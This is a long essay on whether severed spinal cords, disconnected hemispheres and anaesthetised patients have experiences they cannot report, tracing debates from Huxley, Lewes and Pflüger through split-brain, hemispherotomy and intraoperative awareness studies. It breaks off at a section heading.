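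Lewes's doctrine that every reflex of a living animal is sentient also makes the acid experiment unnecessary. A simple withdrawal from a pinch would involve feeling just as surely as the change of foot, so choice would no longer distinguish movements that involve feeling from those that don't.

### Huxley's automata and the sergeant

In *On the Hypothesis that Animals Are Automata, and Its History*, Huxley accepted an injured man's report that he felt nothing below the cut in his spinal cord, and inferred that a frog's severed cord probably feels nothing either. Yet the frog's leg still wipes away acid purposively, so on his argument purposive movement does not require feeling. Frogs that keep more of the brain can balance and dodge obstacles, and Huxley thought this was mechanical too. He suggested that a machine that does so much without consciousness might do everything a frog does.

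He took a human parallel from a case that the French physician Mesnet had published. A bullet had fractured the left side of a sergeant's skull at the battle of Bazeilles in 1870, and the wound paralysed his right side for a year. Three or four months after the injury, the sergeant began to have strange spells, which came every 15 to 30 days and lasted 15 to 30 hours. They continued after the paralysis had largely cleared up, though by then he was healthy and intelligent between spells and worked as a hospital attendant. During a spell he walked, ate, smoked, dressed and went to bed as usual, but he did not react to pins or strong electric shocks, and he drank vinegar as readily as water. Touch seemed to guide nearly everything he did.

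Once, in the garden, the sergeant dropped his cane and someone put it back in his hand. He felt along its bent handle, seemed to listen, and called out to a comrade that the enemy were coming, at least twenty. Then he reached behind him for a cartridge, mimed loading, and lay down in the grass to take aim. Another time he wrote to his general to recommend himself for a medal. When Mesnet put a screen between his eyes and his hands, his writing soon became illegible and he stopped. When Mesnet removed the screen, he resumed where he had left off. Mesnet also gave him a stack of ten sheets and pulled away the top one after he had written a line or two. The sergeant showed slight surprise and went on writing on the sheet below. Mesnet repeated this until the sergeant reached the fifth sheet, which held only his signature. The sergeant then looked back to the top of the page, moved his lips as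 if reading, and wrote corrections where the missing words would have been.

Huxley said that nobody could prove whether the sergeant was conscious during these spells. He thought the example of the frog justified assuming that the man was then "a mere insensible machine".

Lewes found this perverse. The sergeant stopped at obstacles, felt them and went round. When Mesnet replaced his ink with water, he looked at the pen, wiped it on his coat and tried again. Lewes asked how a man who could not speak, or who spoke an unknown language, could ever show that he felt anything if this was not evidence of touch and sight. He compared the sergeant with sleepwalkers and with epileptic patients who act out a dream. He argued that losing normal control does not make an organism a different kind of thing, just as a mail-coach does not become a wheelbarrow when its coachman is drunk.

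Lewes has the better argument. Huxley reasons from the injured man to the spinal frog, then to frogs with more of the brain intact, and then to the sergeant. Only the injured man can say what he feels at the time, and his answer concerns legs whose nerves no longer reach his brain. The sergeant's wound had not removed the front of his brain, which Huxley considered the organ of consciousness. His insensibility to pins and vinegar shows only that he had lost some kinds of feeling, not all of them.

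### Does feeling ever affect action?

Huxley argued that other animals probably have some consciousness, because it was unlikely to have sprung up suddenly in human beings. But he denied that it affects their behaviour. He compared it to a locomotive's steam-whistle, which accompanies the working of the engine without influencing its machinery. He then applied this view, known as epiphenomenalism, to people as well. On his account, the feeling of willing an act is a sign of the brain state that causes the act, and does not itself cause it.

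The frogs and the sergeant do not show that experience never causes action. Huxley may have been right that some purposive acts happen without any experience, but experience could still cause many others. Lewes pointed out that even if the brain were the only seat of feeling, a mutilated animal's ability to perform an action without its brain would not show that a whole animal performs it without using its brain.

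Huxley's comparison has another fault. He wrote that the frog goes through its performances "quite as well without consciousness" as with it. Yet by his own description, a frog without the front of its brain will starve with food in front of it. It has lost something it needs to survive, which might be consciousness or might be brain machinery that works unconsciously. The operation removes both together, so we cannot tell from it which loss explains the starving. The Spectator's *Professor Huxley on Animal Automata* made the same point about the sergeant in November 1874. The sergeant's spells took away most of his consciousness and most of his power to start anything new. Either loss might have caused the other, or the injury might have caused both.

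The Spectator added an argument from ordinary life. A man who knows he is about to sneeze does not think that knowing it causes the sneeze, but when he decides to read Professor Huxley's article, he does think the decision makes him pick up the magazine. Huxley gave the same account of both cases, so he needed to explain why they seem so different. This demand is reasonable, but it does not refute his view. People can be wrong about why they act, and an epiphenomenalist may say that a sneeze and a decision come from different brain processes, and that the process behind the decision also produces an impression of control.

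Huxley needed two further premises to reach his conclusion. The first is that physical events in the nerves and brain are enough to produce every movement, in intact animals as well as damaged ones. Many physiologists believed this, but in 1874 nobody had come close to tracing a deliberate act through the brain. The second is that a feeling is distinct from the nervous process that accompanies it. Lewes denied this. He thought the two were like the convex and concave sides of one surface, so that whatever the process does, the feeling does. If a hand sliding over a table meets a wet patch, it stops or turns, and Lewes was willing to say that the sensation turned it, whereas the whistle in Huxley's analogy never alters the train's course. Someone could therefore accept everything Huxley said about nerves and still reject epiphenomenalism.

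### James on continuity and on pain

James had held a version of epiphenomenalism in his youth, but by 1879 he thought that experiments on frogs could not settle the matter. Huxley began with the spinal cord and argued that since it acts intelligently without consciousness, the brain's intelligence may be just as mechanical. Pflüger and Lewes began with the brain and argued that since its intelligence is accompanied by consciousness, the cord's lesser intelligence must be accompanied by a lesser consciousness. James wrote, as Klein quotes him, that "you can either level up or level down", and he expected such arguments to "eat each other up to all eternity". He repeated this view in *The Principles of Psychology*.

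Continuity implies only that the cord and the brain should resemble each other, not whether to reason from the cord to the brain or from the brain to the cord. Huxley began with the cord because a man with a spinal injury denies feeling anything in his legs. Lewes thought this denial was worthless as evidence about the cord. More experiments on what headless frogs can do would not have settled the dispute, since each side could already describe the results in its own terms.

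James himself argued against epiphenomenalism on different grounds. In his chapter on the automaton theory, he observed that pleasures generally accompany what is good for an animal and pains what harms it. Burns hurt, and breathing after near-suffocation is a relief. Natural selection can explain this pattern if feelings affect behaviour, because an animal that enjoyed suffocating would not live long enough to breed. But if feelings have no effects, selection cannot act on them, and there is no obvious reason why burning should not feel pleasant and breathing painful. He added that consciousness is most intense when we hesitate between courses of action and fades as an action becomes habitual, as we would expect if it helps us choose.

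An epiphenomenalist can answer that fixed laws tie each kind of feeling to a kind of brain state. Selection favours the brain state that makes an animal avoid fire, and pain comes with it. But the epiphenomenalist must then accept an awkward coincidence, that the laws attach pain to that state and not to the one that makes the animal eat. James's argument does not prove that feelings are causes. It has less force against Lewes's view, where the feeling and the brain process are the same thing and selection acts on both at once.

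None of this shows whether the severed cord feels. If James was right, pain probably affects behavior in animals that have it, but a cord might still pull a leg away without any pain, as a thermostat switches off a heater.

### Did a research programme end the dispute?

By about 1900 most physiologists sided with Pflüger's opponents. Klein argues that no experiment had persuaded them. Experiments could show which cut abolishes which ability, but not whether choice is a mark of consciousness, because a researcher has to adopt some mark before testing anything for consciousness. On his account, they sided against Pflüger because explaining movement by reflexes alone gave physiologists and psychologists a great deal of productive work. In the 2018 journal version of his argument, Klein writes a little more guardedly that the reflex programme came "to seem more fruitful on the whole".

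His most telling example is a 1911 laboratory manual by the Harvard physiologist Walter Cannon. Cannon tells students how to do the acid experiment, then says that purposive movements are not necessarily intended. He says the frog is probably repeating movements it developed when it was intact, but he cites no evidence. This was Lotze's old reply, which had run into trouble decades earlier, yet Cannon presented it to students as more or less settled. In 1930 the psychologist B. F. Skinner wrote his doctoral dissertation on extending the reflex to all behaviour.

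This historical account is plausible, though a textbook and a dissertation show more clearly that the mechanists had won than why they won. Unlike a purely experimental account, it also explains how the question could disappear from physiology even though neither side had refuted the other's arguments.

Klein goes further and treats epiphenomenalism and its rival, the view that experience affects behaviour, as rules of method that are not strictly true or false. Scientists judge such rules by the research they make possible. That seems too strong. A physiologist may reasonably decide to leave feeling out of every explanation, but that decision does not determine whether the frog felt the acid. If it did, something bad happened to it, whatever the physiologist's method. Klein does say that the parties agreed that animals have experiences and disagreed about what experience does. But whether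 the spinal cord feels was a separate question, and he treats it as depending on the dispute about behavioural marks.

The success of the reflex programme is also not quite as neutral as he suggests. Each time researchers explain a movement by tracing its circuit, it becomes a little more likely that circuits are enough to explain movement in general. That supports one of Huxley's two missing premises. It also weakens Pflüger's original inference, because a change of foot is not a sign of feeling if the cord's wiring would produce it whether or not the cord felt anything. It barely affects Lewes's position, since he never claimed that feeling was an extra force acting on the nerves.

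## Could part of a body have experience that the person cannot report?

Huxley argued that the spinal cord below an injury does not feel, starting from the injured man's denial that he feels anything below the cut. In *On the Hypothesis that Animals Are Automata, and Its History*, he conceded that logic cannot refute someone who thinks the lower cord is conscious but mute. But nobody could prove it either, so Huxley applied the legal maxim *De non apparentibus et de non existentibus eadem est ratio*, which treats what does not appear as if it did not exist.

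A court needs such a rule because it has to reach a verdict, and it can expect each side to produce whatever evidence it has. The cord can't produce any through the man's mouth. Let *D* stand for the man's denial and *E*, as before, for "the severed cord feels the pinch". He would say the same whether or not *E* is true:

$$\frac{P(D\mid E)}{P(D\mid \text{not }E)}\approx 1$$

The denial is good evidence that his brain registers no pain from the foot, but it doesn't change the probability that his spinal cord registers pain.

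Applied strictly, the maxim would also rule out other people's feelings, since those don't "appear" to us either. Huxley had just said that nobody can prove the presence or absence of consciousness in any brain but their own, and that we assume it in other people by analogy. He attributed consciousness to other people but not to the spinal cord because other people resemble us more, which is an argument from similarity.

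Huxley had a better argument, based on which injuries abolish consciousness. A man with a damaged spinal cord stays conscious however close the damage is to the brain, though he loses feeling from the parts below it. Pressure on the front of the brain, or extensive injury to it, abolishes consciousness. Huxley concluded that human consciousness very probably depends on the front of the brain and that the rest of the nervous system has nothing to do with it. The observations support only the narrower claim that the man who talks to the doctor can stay conscious without his lower cord but not without the front of his brain. Doctors judged consciousness by what the man said and did, so they would not have detected a second consciousness in the cord in either case.

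Huxley had been more careful in 1870, when he wrote that the severed piece of a man's spinal cord is "void of any connection with his consciousness", which is all that the man's denial supports. In 1874 he called the same piece of cord "devoid of consciousness", though he had learned nothing about cords in between that justified the change.

### One injury, two sufferers

Pflüger drew the opposite conclusion from his kittens. He claimed, in a passage that Huxley quoted in 1870, that a kitten with a divided spinal cord has two souls. In his view, the front half cries, runs, bites and scratches of its own accord, and the back half feels, wills and moves just as voluntarily. He reasoned that mind is a function of grey matter, which keeps its powers on both sides of the cut.

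Huxley thought this was the only logical view for anyone who gives a frog a soul. Suppose someone cuts off a frog's head just in front of the medulla and sends the head and the trunk 200 miles apart. Each goes on behaving as purposively as before. If only one of them has the soul, purposive movement doesn't need a soul. If both have it, the soul must act in two places at once, stretch the whole distance, or have split in two, and Huxley could not see how such a thing would differ from matter. This is a problem for anyone who believes in an indivisible soul, but not for someone who thinks, as Pflüger did, that feeling is something grey matter does, because two pieces of tissue can each do the same thing.

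In 1875 The Spectator proposed a version of this idea without souls, suggesting that the injury might break the man's "sensitive individuality" into two fragments. The more important fragment would feel nothing and say so, while the lesser one would suffer and try to remove the cause but have no connection to the organs of speech. The article compared the man to a worm cut in two with a spade. Each half crawls away and, if the worm could suffer at all, each half probably still can. On this view, the lower body had no separate feeling until the accident turned it from part of one conscious creature into an independent and much simpler one.

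The Spectator also suggested a test. Some people enjoy having their feet tickled and stretch them out for more. The writer guessed that if such a man broke his spine, his legs would still not jerk away from the tickling, and thought this would show that something of the old individual survived below the break. But the test would show only whether the spinal cord keeps the man's habits. If his legs did jerk away, the reason might be that his brain had been suppressing a withdrawal reflex before the injury, and a cord that kept the habit might do so without feeling anything. The article put little weight on the two-sufferer account, calling it no less probable than its rivals and warning against basing a theory of animals on a riddle.

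The spinal cord can still move the body after brain death, when no one is left to report or deny a feeling. Doctors declare brain death when the whole brain has permanently stopped working, but a ventilator can keep the heart beating and the spinal cord alive for a while. Fingers may twitch and legs may bend. Occasionally both arms rise and cross over the chest, a movement that doctors call the Lazarus sign and attribute to the cord. It looks much more like a human act than a leg pulling away from a pinch does, but it is better evidence of feeling only if a cord that feels would be more likely to produce it than one that doesn't. Doctors are no more willing to attribute feeling to the cord in these cases than when a patient can say "I felt nothing", so that denial was probably never what persuaded them.

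If neither the denial nor the purposive movement changes the probability that the spinal cord feels, much depends on how probable that was to begin with. Parsimony doesn't seem to settle this, because Huxley's view requires only one subject where The Spectator's requires two, but it also requires a longer law. "Working grey matter feels" is shorter than "working grey matter feels if it is at the front of the brain", and anyone who prefers the longer law should be able to say what the front of the brain adds. Similarity is a more useful guide, especially if we start with tissue that is more likely than the cord to have experience. A cerebral hemisphere plainly supports experience when it is connected to the rest of the brain and body, and surgeons have disconnected hemispheres in two ways.

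### The split brain

The corpus callosum is a thick band of nerve fibres that joins the two cerebral hemispheres. Surgeons have cut it in people with severe epilepsy to stop seizures spreading, and in the 1960s Roger Sperry, Michael Gazzaniga and others began testing these "split-brain" patients. The tests relied on the fact that whatever a person sees to the left of the point they are looking at goes to the right hemisphere, which also has most of the control over the left hand. Whatever they see to the right goes to the left hemisphere, which in most people controls speech.

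In the classic result, an experimenter flashes a picture on the left and a split-brain patient says there was nothing there, but his left hand picks out the matching object. In *Split-Brain*, de Haan, Corballis and colleagues (2020) describe a patient called Joe who saw the word "Texas" on his left and drew a cowboy hat with his left hand. When he talked about the drawing, he gave no sign of knowing why he had made it.

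In *A Divided Mind*, LeDoux, Wilson and Gazzaniga (1977) tested a boy known as P.S., whose right hemisphere had an unusual amount of language but could not produce speech. They asked him questions aloud with the key words left out, and flashed the missing words to the left of centre for 100 to 150 milliseconds. He replied by arranging Scrabble letters, mostly with his left hand. When they said "Who" and flashed "are you", he spelled "Paul", his name. When they asked what job he would pick, he spelled "automobile race", although he often said aloud that he was going to be a draftsman. He could not name the flashed words on any of these trials.

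P.S. also rated 16 words on a scale from 1 (good) to 7 (bad), and he consistently rated them more negatively when they were presented to his right hemisphere. About a month later, he rated another list on a five-point scale, and his two hemispheres gave the same rating to 12 of the 16 words. The researchers noticed that he was calm on the day his hemispheres agreed and hard to manage on the day they didn't. This is intriguing, but it is based on only two days of observing one boy.

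So P.S. could respond to a stimulus by arranging letters even though his spoken answers gave no sign of it. An experimenter who applied Huxley's maxim to the spoken answers would not have gone on to test him with letters. LeDoux and colleagues concluded that both of his hemispheres were conscious. They also suggested that language might be necessary for the richer parts of mental life, because there was no such evidence of consciousness in the right hemispheres of other patients, which had little language. But they had used language to get the evidence, so a right hemisphere that felt just as much but couldn't spell would have given them the same results as one that felt nothing.

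Even the claim that split-brain patients contain two subjects is in dispute. In *Split brain*, Pinto, Neville and colleagues (2017) tested two patients whose scans confirmed a completely cut callosum. The patients could not compare stimuli across the two halves of the visual field, as would be expected if each half had a separate perceiver. Yet they could tell when something appeared anywhere in view, and could respond with either hand or in words. The researchers concluded that cutting the callosum had divided the patients' perception but not their consciousness. Pinto, Villa and colleagues (2023) took the same position after further tests, in *Visual integration across fixation*.

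Volz and Gazzaniga (2018) replied that the hemispheres may be cueing each other. An eye or face movement too slight for an onlooker to notice could signal to one hemisphere where the other had seen a flash. Deeper fibres, which the surgeon leaves intact, might also carry some of the information, and each hemisphere has some control over the arm on its own side. Pinto's own group cautioned, according to Discover, that both patients had their operations decades earlier and may have developed new ways of sharing information. These mechanisms could explain how two subjects come to behave like one, but they do not show that there are two subjects.

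Pinto and Volz both helped write the 2020 review by de Haan and colleagues, which concluded that the evidence cannot yet settle the question. Philosophers have mostly resisted the idea of two minds, according to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2017), while prominent neuropsychologists have often assumed it.

The review proposes a test that requires neither speech nor hand movements. The patient silently chooses one of four options and indicates the choice by imagining something, while a scanner reads the imagery from each hemisphere separately. Two independent choosers would match about a quarter of the time by chance, and ten times in a row only about once in a million. Steady agreement would therefore be evidence against two deciders, but not conclusive evidence, because two subjects with the same tastes will often choose alike. The hemispheres of P.S., for example, had shared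 a childhood and mostly liked the same things.

A small part of the corpus callosum may be enough to keep the two halves of the brain working as one. *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy* describes a patient, BT, whose surgeon left a small piece of the callosum uncut at the back. On simple tests that usually reveal a split brain, BT did as well as people with an intact callosum.

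On the question of the severed spinal cord, split-brain patients establish at most that a person can sincerely say "I saw nothing" when something else in the same head took in the picture and acted on it. The case for consciousness in P.S.'s right hemisphere rests on its answers to open-ended questions. That hemisphere also kept its connections to the senses, the brainstem and the body, whereas a severed cord stays connected to only some of the body and doesn't answer questions.

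### Islands of awareness

Bayne, Seth and Massimini (2020), in *Are There Islands of Awareness?*, ask whether experience could survive in isolated brain tissue as an "island of awareness", a conscious stream that is not shaped by sensory input and cannot be expressed through movement. Dreams and hallucinations under the anaesthetic ketamine come close, but they are not true islands because people can describe them after waking.

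One candidate is a brain outside its skull. Researchers have removed the brains of pigs up to four hours after death and restored circulation and some cell functions for several hours. They saw spontaneous activity at synapses, the junctions between nerve cells, but no organised activity across the brain. The fluid they pumped through the brains contained a substance that suppresses nerve activity, so nobody knows what the brains would have done without it.

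The severed cord still receives signals from the skin and moves the legs, so it is not an island in this sense. Some philosophers hold that experience depends on a continuing exchange between a nervous system and its surroundings. On that view, the cord is a better candidate for experience than an isolated hemisphere.

Hemispherotomy, an operation for severe childhood epilepsy, comes closest to making an island in a living person. The surgeon disconnects the diseased hemisphere, or a large part of it, from the rest of the brain, but leaves it in the skull with its blood supply. The child can still use the other hemisphere to say how they feel. Nobody can question the isolated tissue, though in some patients it may keep a connection from the organs of smell.

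Colombo, Favaro and colleagues (2025), in *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex*, analysed scalp recordings of electrical activity (EEG) from ten awake children, made before the operation and between 7 and 35 months after it. Seven had lost the connections of a whole hemisphere and three those of a large region at the back of one. The researchers measured how quickly the power of the signal falls as its frequency rises, which follows roughly

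$$P(f)\propto f^{\beta}$$

where $\beta$ is a negative number. It becomes more negative as slow waves come to dominate, as they do in deep sleep and under many anaesthetics. After the operation, $\beta$ fell in the isolated cortex of all ten children. The team compared them with 44 healthy children who had been recorded awake and asleep. The isolated cortex came out between the middle and the deepest stages of non-REM sleep, the kind with fewer vivid dreams, while the connected hemisphere stayed close to wakefulness.

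The connected hemisphere had also lost its links to the other hemisphere, but it showed no significant slowing. The disconnected hemisphere therefore more likely slowed because it lost the signals that normally keep the cortex awake, which come from the brainstem and the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain.

Colombo and colleagues infer, provisionally, that awareness in the isolated cortex is absent or reduced. That seems the best reading, but the evidence does not establish that awareness is absent. In three studies that woke people from non-REM sleep, only 22 to 50 per cent said they had been experiencing nothing. Even in the deepest stage, the figure is about 70 per cent. People with Angelman syndrome, a genetic disorder, can be awake and conscious with large slow waves. A scalp recording can also miss a small region behaving differently from its surroundings. Other evidence points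 towards absence. The children's slow waves resembled the type that best predicts a report of no experience, and they lacked the faster bursts that the thalamus normally adds in sleep.

Brain scans had seemed more compatible with experience in an isolated hemisphere. Blauwblomme, Demertzi and colleagues (2020), in *Complete hemispherotomy leads to lateralized functional organization and lower level of consciousness*, studied two children and found that activity in the isolated hemisphere resembled that of patients with minimal consciousness. Bauer, Gauvry and colleagues (2026), in *Default-mode network activity is retained in the isolated hemisphere*, scanned 26 people after the operation, but the isolated hemisphere was intact enough to analyse in only eight. In those eight, it still showed the default-mode network, a set of regions whose activity rises and falls together and is greatest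 when people daydream or remember. This network's activity usually falls when activity in certain other regions rises, but that pattern had weakened.

Bauer and colleagues treat the network as necessary for consciousness but not sufficient. It may not even be necessary, since psychedelic drugs can disrupt it during vivid experiences. The network can also persist in deep sleep, under anaesthesia and in coma. A cortex in deep sleep could therefore produce both the scan and the EEG results, so they don't really conflict.

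Bayne and colleagues explain that whether stimulation could wake the isolated hemisphere depends on what the brainstem and thalamus contribute. These structures might only switch the cortex on, in which case some other stimulus could do the same. Or their activity might be part of what having an experience consists in, in which case no hemisphere could have one without them. If even cortex goes into something like deep sleep when it loses this input, a spinal cord that has also lost it seems less likely to feel anything, though that assumes the cord would need the same input in order to feel.

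Bayne and colleagues would look for islands of awareness by measuring the complexity of the tissue's activity with methods that researchers have validated on people who can report their experience. The title of a reply letter from the University of Liège, *Islands of Awareness or Cortical Complexity?*, suggests the worry that complexity and experience may go together in a whole brain but not in a piece of one. The spinal cord is harder still to assess, because no one has been able to say which states of their severed cord felt like something.

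If an island were found, it would be unclear whose experience it was. There might be a second subject, whose interests could conflict with those of the person who talks. Or one person might have two streams of experience and be able to describe only one of them. For the man with the broken back, "I felt nothing" would be true if his spinal cord were a separate subject in pain, but sincerely mistaken if the pain were his own.

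### Hidden experience in an undamaged brain

The same line of thought applies to brains that nobody has cut:

1. Some feature of brain activity makes it an experience.
2. Reporting an experience takes something further, a route from that activity to memory and then to speech or gesture.
3. Activity can have the feature without having the route.
4. So a brain can contain experiences that the person is unable to report.

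The philosopher Derek Shiller calls such experiences "hidden qualia" (qualia are felt qualities). The research organisation Rethink Priorities has examined the bolder hypothesis that brains contain conscious subsystems whose experiences the person cannot access.

The argument depends mostly on the third step. If a state becomes an experience by being widely available to the rest of the brain, then the ability to report it more or less comes with it. Recurrent processing theory holds instead that experience depends on neither attention nor report. Its supporters appeal to experiments in which people see a grid of letters for an instant. They can name only a few, but if a signal straight afterwards picks out one row, they can name most of that row, whichever it is. They may have experienced the whole grid and lost most of it before they could speak, or they may have stored the letters unconsciously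 until the signal brought one row into experience, as the passenger's question may have done for the absent-minded driver. Even if they did experience the whole grid, they could have reported each letter if the signal had come in time, which is very different from having an experience that no question could ever lead them to report.

If a certain pattern of activity in a hemisphere is enough for hidden experience, the same pattern in a lobe or a smaller patch may be enough too. These regions overlap, so the number of subjects in one head would depend on where we draw the lines. Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory tries to draw them in a way that isn't arbitrary. Φ measures how much information a system holds as a whole beyond what its parts hold separately, and the theory places consciousness where Φ reaches a peak. In an intact brain, the highest peak covers both hemispheres. According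 to *An information integration theory of consciousness*, cutting the callosum replaces that one system with two smaller ones. This is very close to The Spectator's idea that an accident can create a second sufferer. It also answers a doubt that de Haan and colleagues mention, that two minds after the operation would imply two minds before it. However, in this version of the theory the two hemispheres and their shared inputs still form a third system with a much lower Φ, so the count is not simply two.

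A harder problem is that investigators learn which brain activity goes with experience by asking people, so hidden experiences will always look like noise or unconscious processing. They could still exist, just as Huxley's maxim did not show that the cord feels nothing. But the case for them has to rest on a theory that has succeeded in explaining reportable experience, and the leading theories disagree about where hidden experience is possible. On higher-order theories, it can occur only in something that can represent its own states, which a hemisphere might do and a severed cord presumably can't. On the global workspace theory, it requires circuits like those at the front and sides of the brain, which the cord also lacks. On integrated information theory, consciousness is a matter of degree, and the severed cord could have a little.

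## Do patients who move under anaesthesia have experiences they later forget?

On 1 October 1842, at a small hospital in Wellow, Nottinghamshire, the surgeon W. Squire Ward cut off the diseased leg of a labourer named James Wombell. British surgeons did not yet have ether or chloroform. Instead, a barrister named W. Topham had put Wombell to sleep by mesmerism, a forerunner of hypnotism in which the operator passed his hands slowly over the patient. The Royal Medical and Chirurgical Society in London heard Topham and Ward's *Account of a case of successful amputation of the thigh* that November. In *Numerous Cases of Surgical Operations Without Pain in the Mesmeric State* (1843), the physician John Elliotson retold the case and attacked the society for how it had received the account.

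The operation took more than twenty minutes, and Topham reported that Wombell lay like a statue. Soon after the second incision he began a low moaning, which came and went until the bandages were on. Ward twice touched the cut end of the sciatic nerve, the main nerve of the leg, with the points of his forceps, and the moaning grew no louder. When Wombell woke, he blessed the Lord that it was all over. He said that he had felt no pain, but had once seemed to hear "a kind of crunching".

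Elliotson thought the crunching was the saw going through the bone. If Wombell did hear the saw, he had at least one experience of the operation. Elliotson blamed the moaning on a bad dream, because it came as often when nothing painful was happening as when something was. He contrasts this with a dying man whom nobody could rouse by shouting, but who grimaced and groaned whenever someone squeezed his thigh. Elliotson accepted that this man was in pain. The timing of a groan is relevant, but a half-severed leg could hurt steadily, whether or not anyone was touching it.

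Most of the speakers at the society thought Wombell was a fraud. One surgeon said that someone had trained him to hide his pain, and others said that patients often bear operations without a sound. Sir Benjamin Brodie, a leading surgeon, suggested that some people hardly feel pain. Elliotson had good answers to these objections. Before the mesmerism, Wombell had been in so much pain that he slept only two hours in seventy and could not bear a light cover on his knee. Minutes before the operation, a slight movement of the bed had woken him in agony. Elliotson also argued that people who endure pain silently still show the effort, citing convicts who made no sound under the lash but bit a bullet until it was as thin as a wafer. Wombell's face and hands stayed slack, and he breathed evenly.

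### Marshall Hall and the leg that kept still

According to Elliotson, the physiologist Marshall Hall, who had done much to make reflexes famous, told the meeting that if an animal is stunned or its leg has lost its connection with the brain, stabbing one leg always makes both legs contract. Wombell's good leg had not moved, so Hall concluded that he was an impostor. In the *Lancet*'s later, more general summary, which Elliotson reprints in *False Accusation* (1851), Hall said that Wombell's perfect insensibility "proved too much", because some reflex movements should have remained once volition was gone. On this argument, a patient's leg may jerk even though he feels nothing, and its stillness is evidence that he is controlling it.

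Elliotson tested the claim on frogs. He cut off their heads and pinched the toes of one leg, and in almost all of about twenty trials only that leg contracted. Ward got the same result with a stunned rabbit. Elliotson also found a passage in which Hall himself described a stunned horse that did not move when someone pricked or tore its skin. These cases refute the "always" in the claim. But the frogs did move the leg that Elliotson pinched, and Wombell moved neither leg. To explain this, Elliotson had to add that mesmerism had numbed the nerves in the leg as well as the brain, and he had little independent evidence for that.

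He gave a better reply in 1851, writing that the other leg does not move during an amputation under chloroform either. General anaesthetics act on the spinal cord as well as the brain, so they can suppress a reflex and consciousness together. Stillness is therefore poor evidence that a patient is awake, just as a jerking leg is poor evidence of pain.

In December 1850, Hall told the society that Wombell had confessed to the trick. He had heard this from a friend, who had heard it from someone else, and he would not name either of them publicly. The following March, Wombell put his mark to a statement that he had never confessed and had felt no pain. The statement is some evidence that he was honest, but he could have felt pain and forgotten it. In Elliotson's account of the debate, nobody raised that possibility, even though Elliotson himself wrote that most "sleep-wakers", people who act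 and talk in a mesmeric state, are aware of others at the time and know nothing about it when they wake.

### Chloroform and the argument from forgetting

Surgeons began using ether in 1846 and chloroform in 1847. Elliotson complained that the doctors who had called Wombell an impostor now believed patients who struggled, shouted or talked under chloroform and afterwards said they had felt nothing. He blamed prejudice against mesmerism. The doctors could have answered that they had no reason to suspect fraud because chloroform works on nearly everyone, but that doesn't explain why some patients shouted. A patient who shouts as the surgeon cuts and remembers nothing may have felt nothing, or may have felt the knife and forgotten it.

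The argument from forgetting is that a patient's later denial is therefore weak evidence about what the operation was like. How weak depends on how often an experience under the drug leaves a memory. Let *m* be the probability that it does, let *E* stand for "the patient felt pain", and let *N* stand for "the patient remembers no pain". If patients who felt nothing never falsely remember pain, then

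$$\frac{P(N\mid E)}{P(N\mid \text{not }E)}=1-m$$

If people nearly always remember pain, *m* is close to one and the ratio is close to zero, so a denial nearly rules pain out. A denial is no evidence either way if the drug blocks memory completely, because *m* is then zero.

In 1978 the philosopher Daniel Dennett took the argument to its extreme in his essay "Why You Can't Make a Computer That Feels Pain". He began with curare, a poison that paralyses the muscles but leaves feeling intact. In the 1940s some doctors used it as an anaesthetic. Their patients lay quietly through surgery and afterwards complained of agony, but at first the doctors did not believe them. Dennett then imagined adding a second drug that has no effect on the experience but later erases all memory of it. These patients would lie still and wake up content, and neither they nor their surgeons could tell from behaviour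 or memory that they had not had a real anaesthetic.

Modern anaesthesia uses drugs with something like both effects. Anaesthetists often give a muscle relaxant that works much as curare does, and several sedatives interfere with memory. In a 1993 trial, I. F. Russell gave 32 women one such sedative, midazolam, with the opioid alfentanil. During surgery, 23 of them responded by moving a hand that the relaxant had not reached, but only three of the 32 later remembered anything. According to a review of such trials, Russell called the combination "general amnesia" rather than "general anaesthesia".

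Experiments on mice show that sedation and forgetting can have different causes. *Cellular and Microcircuit Mechanisms of Anesthetic Disruption of Conscious-State Organization* describes mice bred without one component of a receptor that the anaesthetic etomidate acts on. The drug sedated them as much as it did ordinary mice, but it did not impair their memory. Etomidate does sedate, unlike Dennett's imaginary drug. But if it impairs memory partly through a separate mechanism, a patient's failure to remember partly reflects that mechanism rather than how deeply they were sedated.

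### Asking during the operation

The obvious remedy is to ask patients what they feel while the surgeon is at work, but the muscle relaxant stops them from answering. The anaesthetist M. E. Tunstall found a way round this for women having caesareans and published it in 1977. The isolated forearm technique keeps the relaxant out of one hand. The University of Auckland's *ConsCIOUS2* protocol, written for a large recent study, sets out the steps:

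1. The researchers check that the patient can follow the commands while awake. They then put a blood-pressure cuff round the forearm that has no drip in it.
2. The anaesthetist gives the anaesthetic. Before the muscle relaxant goes in, the team inflates the cuff to 50 mmHg above the patient's systolic pressure, the peak pressure in the arteries. Blood carrying the relaxant can't get past the cuff, so the hand can still move.
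3. Someone says the patient's name and "squeeze my hand".
4. The anaesthetist passes a breathing tube between the vocal cords, which is called intubation. Within ten seconds, a second set of commands begins. A patient who squeezes may hear a further command, such as to squeeze twice if in pain.
5. The team uses a monitor to confirm that the hand was not paralysed. After 20 minutes, they let the cuff down.
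6. Researchers question the patient about memories of the operation within a day, and again after a week.

The technique is meant to detect what anaesthetists call connected consciousness, which is experience of the surroundings during intended general anaesthesia, whether or not the patient remembers it. Asking patients at the time avoids relying on their memory, but the question may itself cause the experience, as with the absent-minded driver, because hearing their name may rouse drowsy patients.

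In *Incidence of Connected Consciousness after Tracheal Intubation* (2017), Robert Sanders and colleagues tested 260 adults at six sites during routine anaesthesia. Twelve (4.6 per cent) responded with a squeeze after intubation, and five of those squeezed again to signal pain. None of the 253 patients questioned later remembered anything from the operation.

*Connected consciousness after tracheal intubation in young adults* (Lennertz, Pryor and colleagues, 2022) reports that 37 of the 338 people tested, aged 18 to 40, responded to commands (11 per cent). This is probably the main result of ConsCIOUS2, because the registry entry that Syfrah reproduces gives the same enrolment as this study, 344. According to a University of Sydney press release, *During general anaesthesia, 1 in 10 people may be 'conscious' following intubation*, nearly half of the responders indicated pain. Nobody remembered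 the commands, though one participant clearly recalled the surgery.

These two studies, which had 49 responders between them, give a rough value for *m*. If the researchers questioned all 49 and none remembered the commands, then *m* is probably below about 6 per cent, because at any higher value there would be less than a one-in-twenty chance that none of them remembered. The ratio above is then at least 0.94, so a patient's failure to remember such an episode barely lowers the odds that it happened. The estimate assumes that the patients were having experiences when they squeezed, and it covers only a minute or two around intubation. People may be more likely to remember a long stretch of surgery.

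### Why the rates differ

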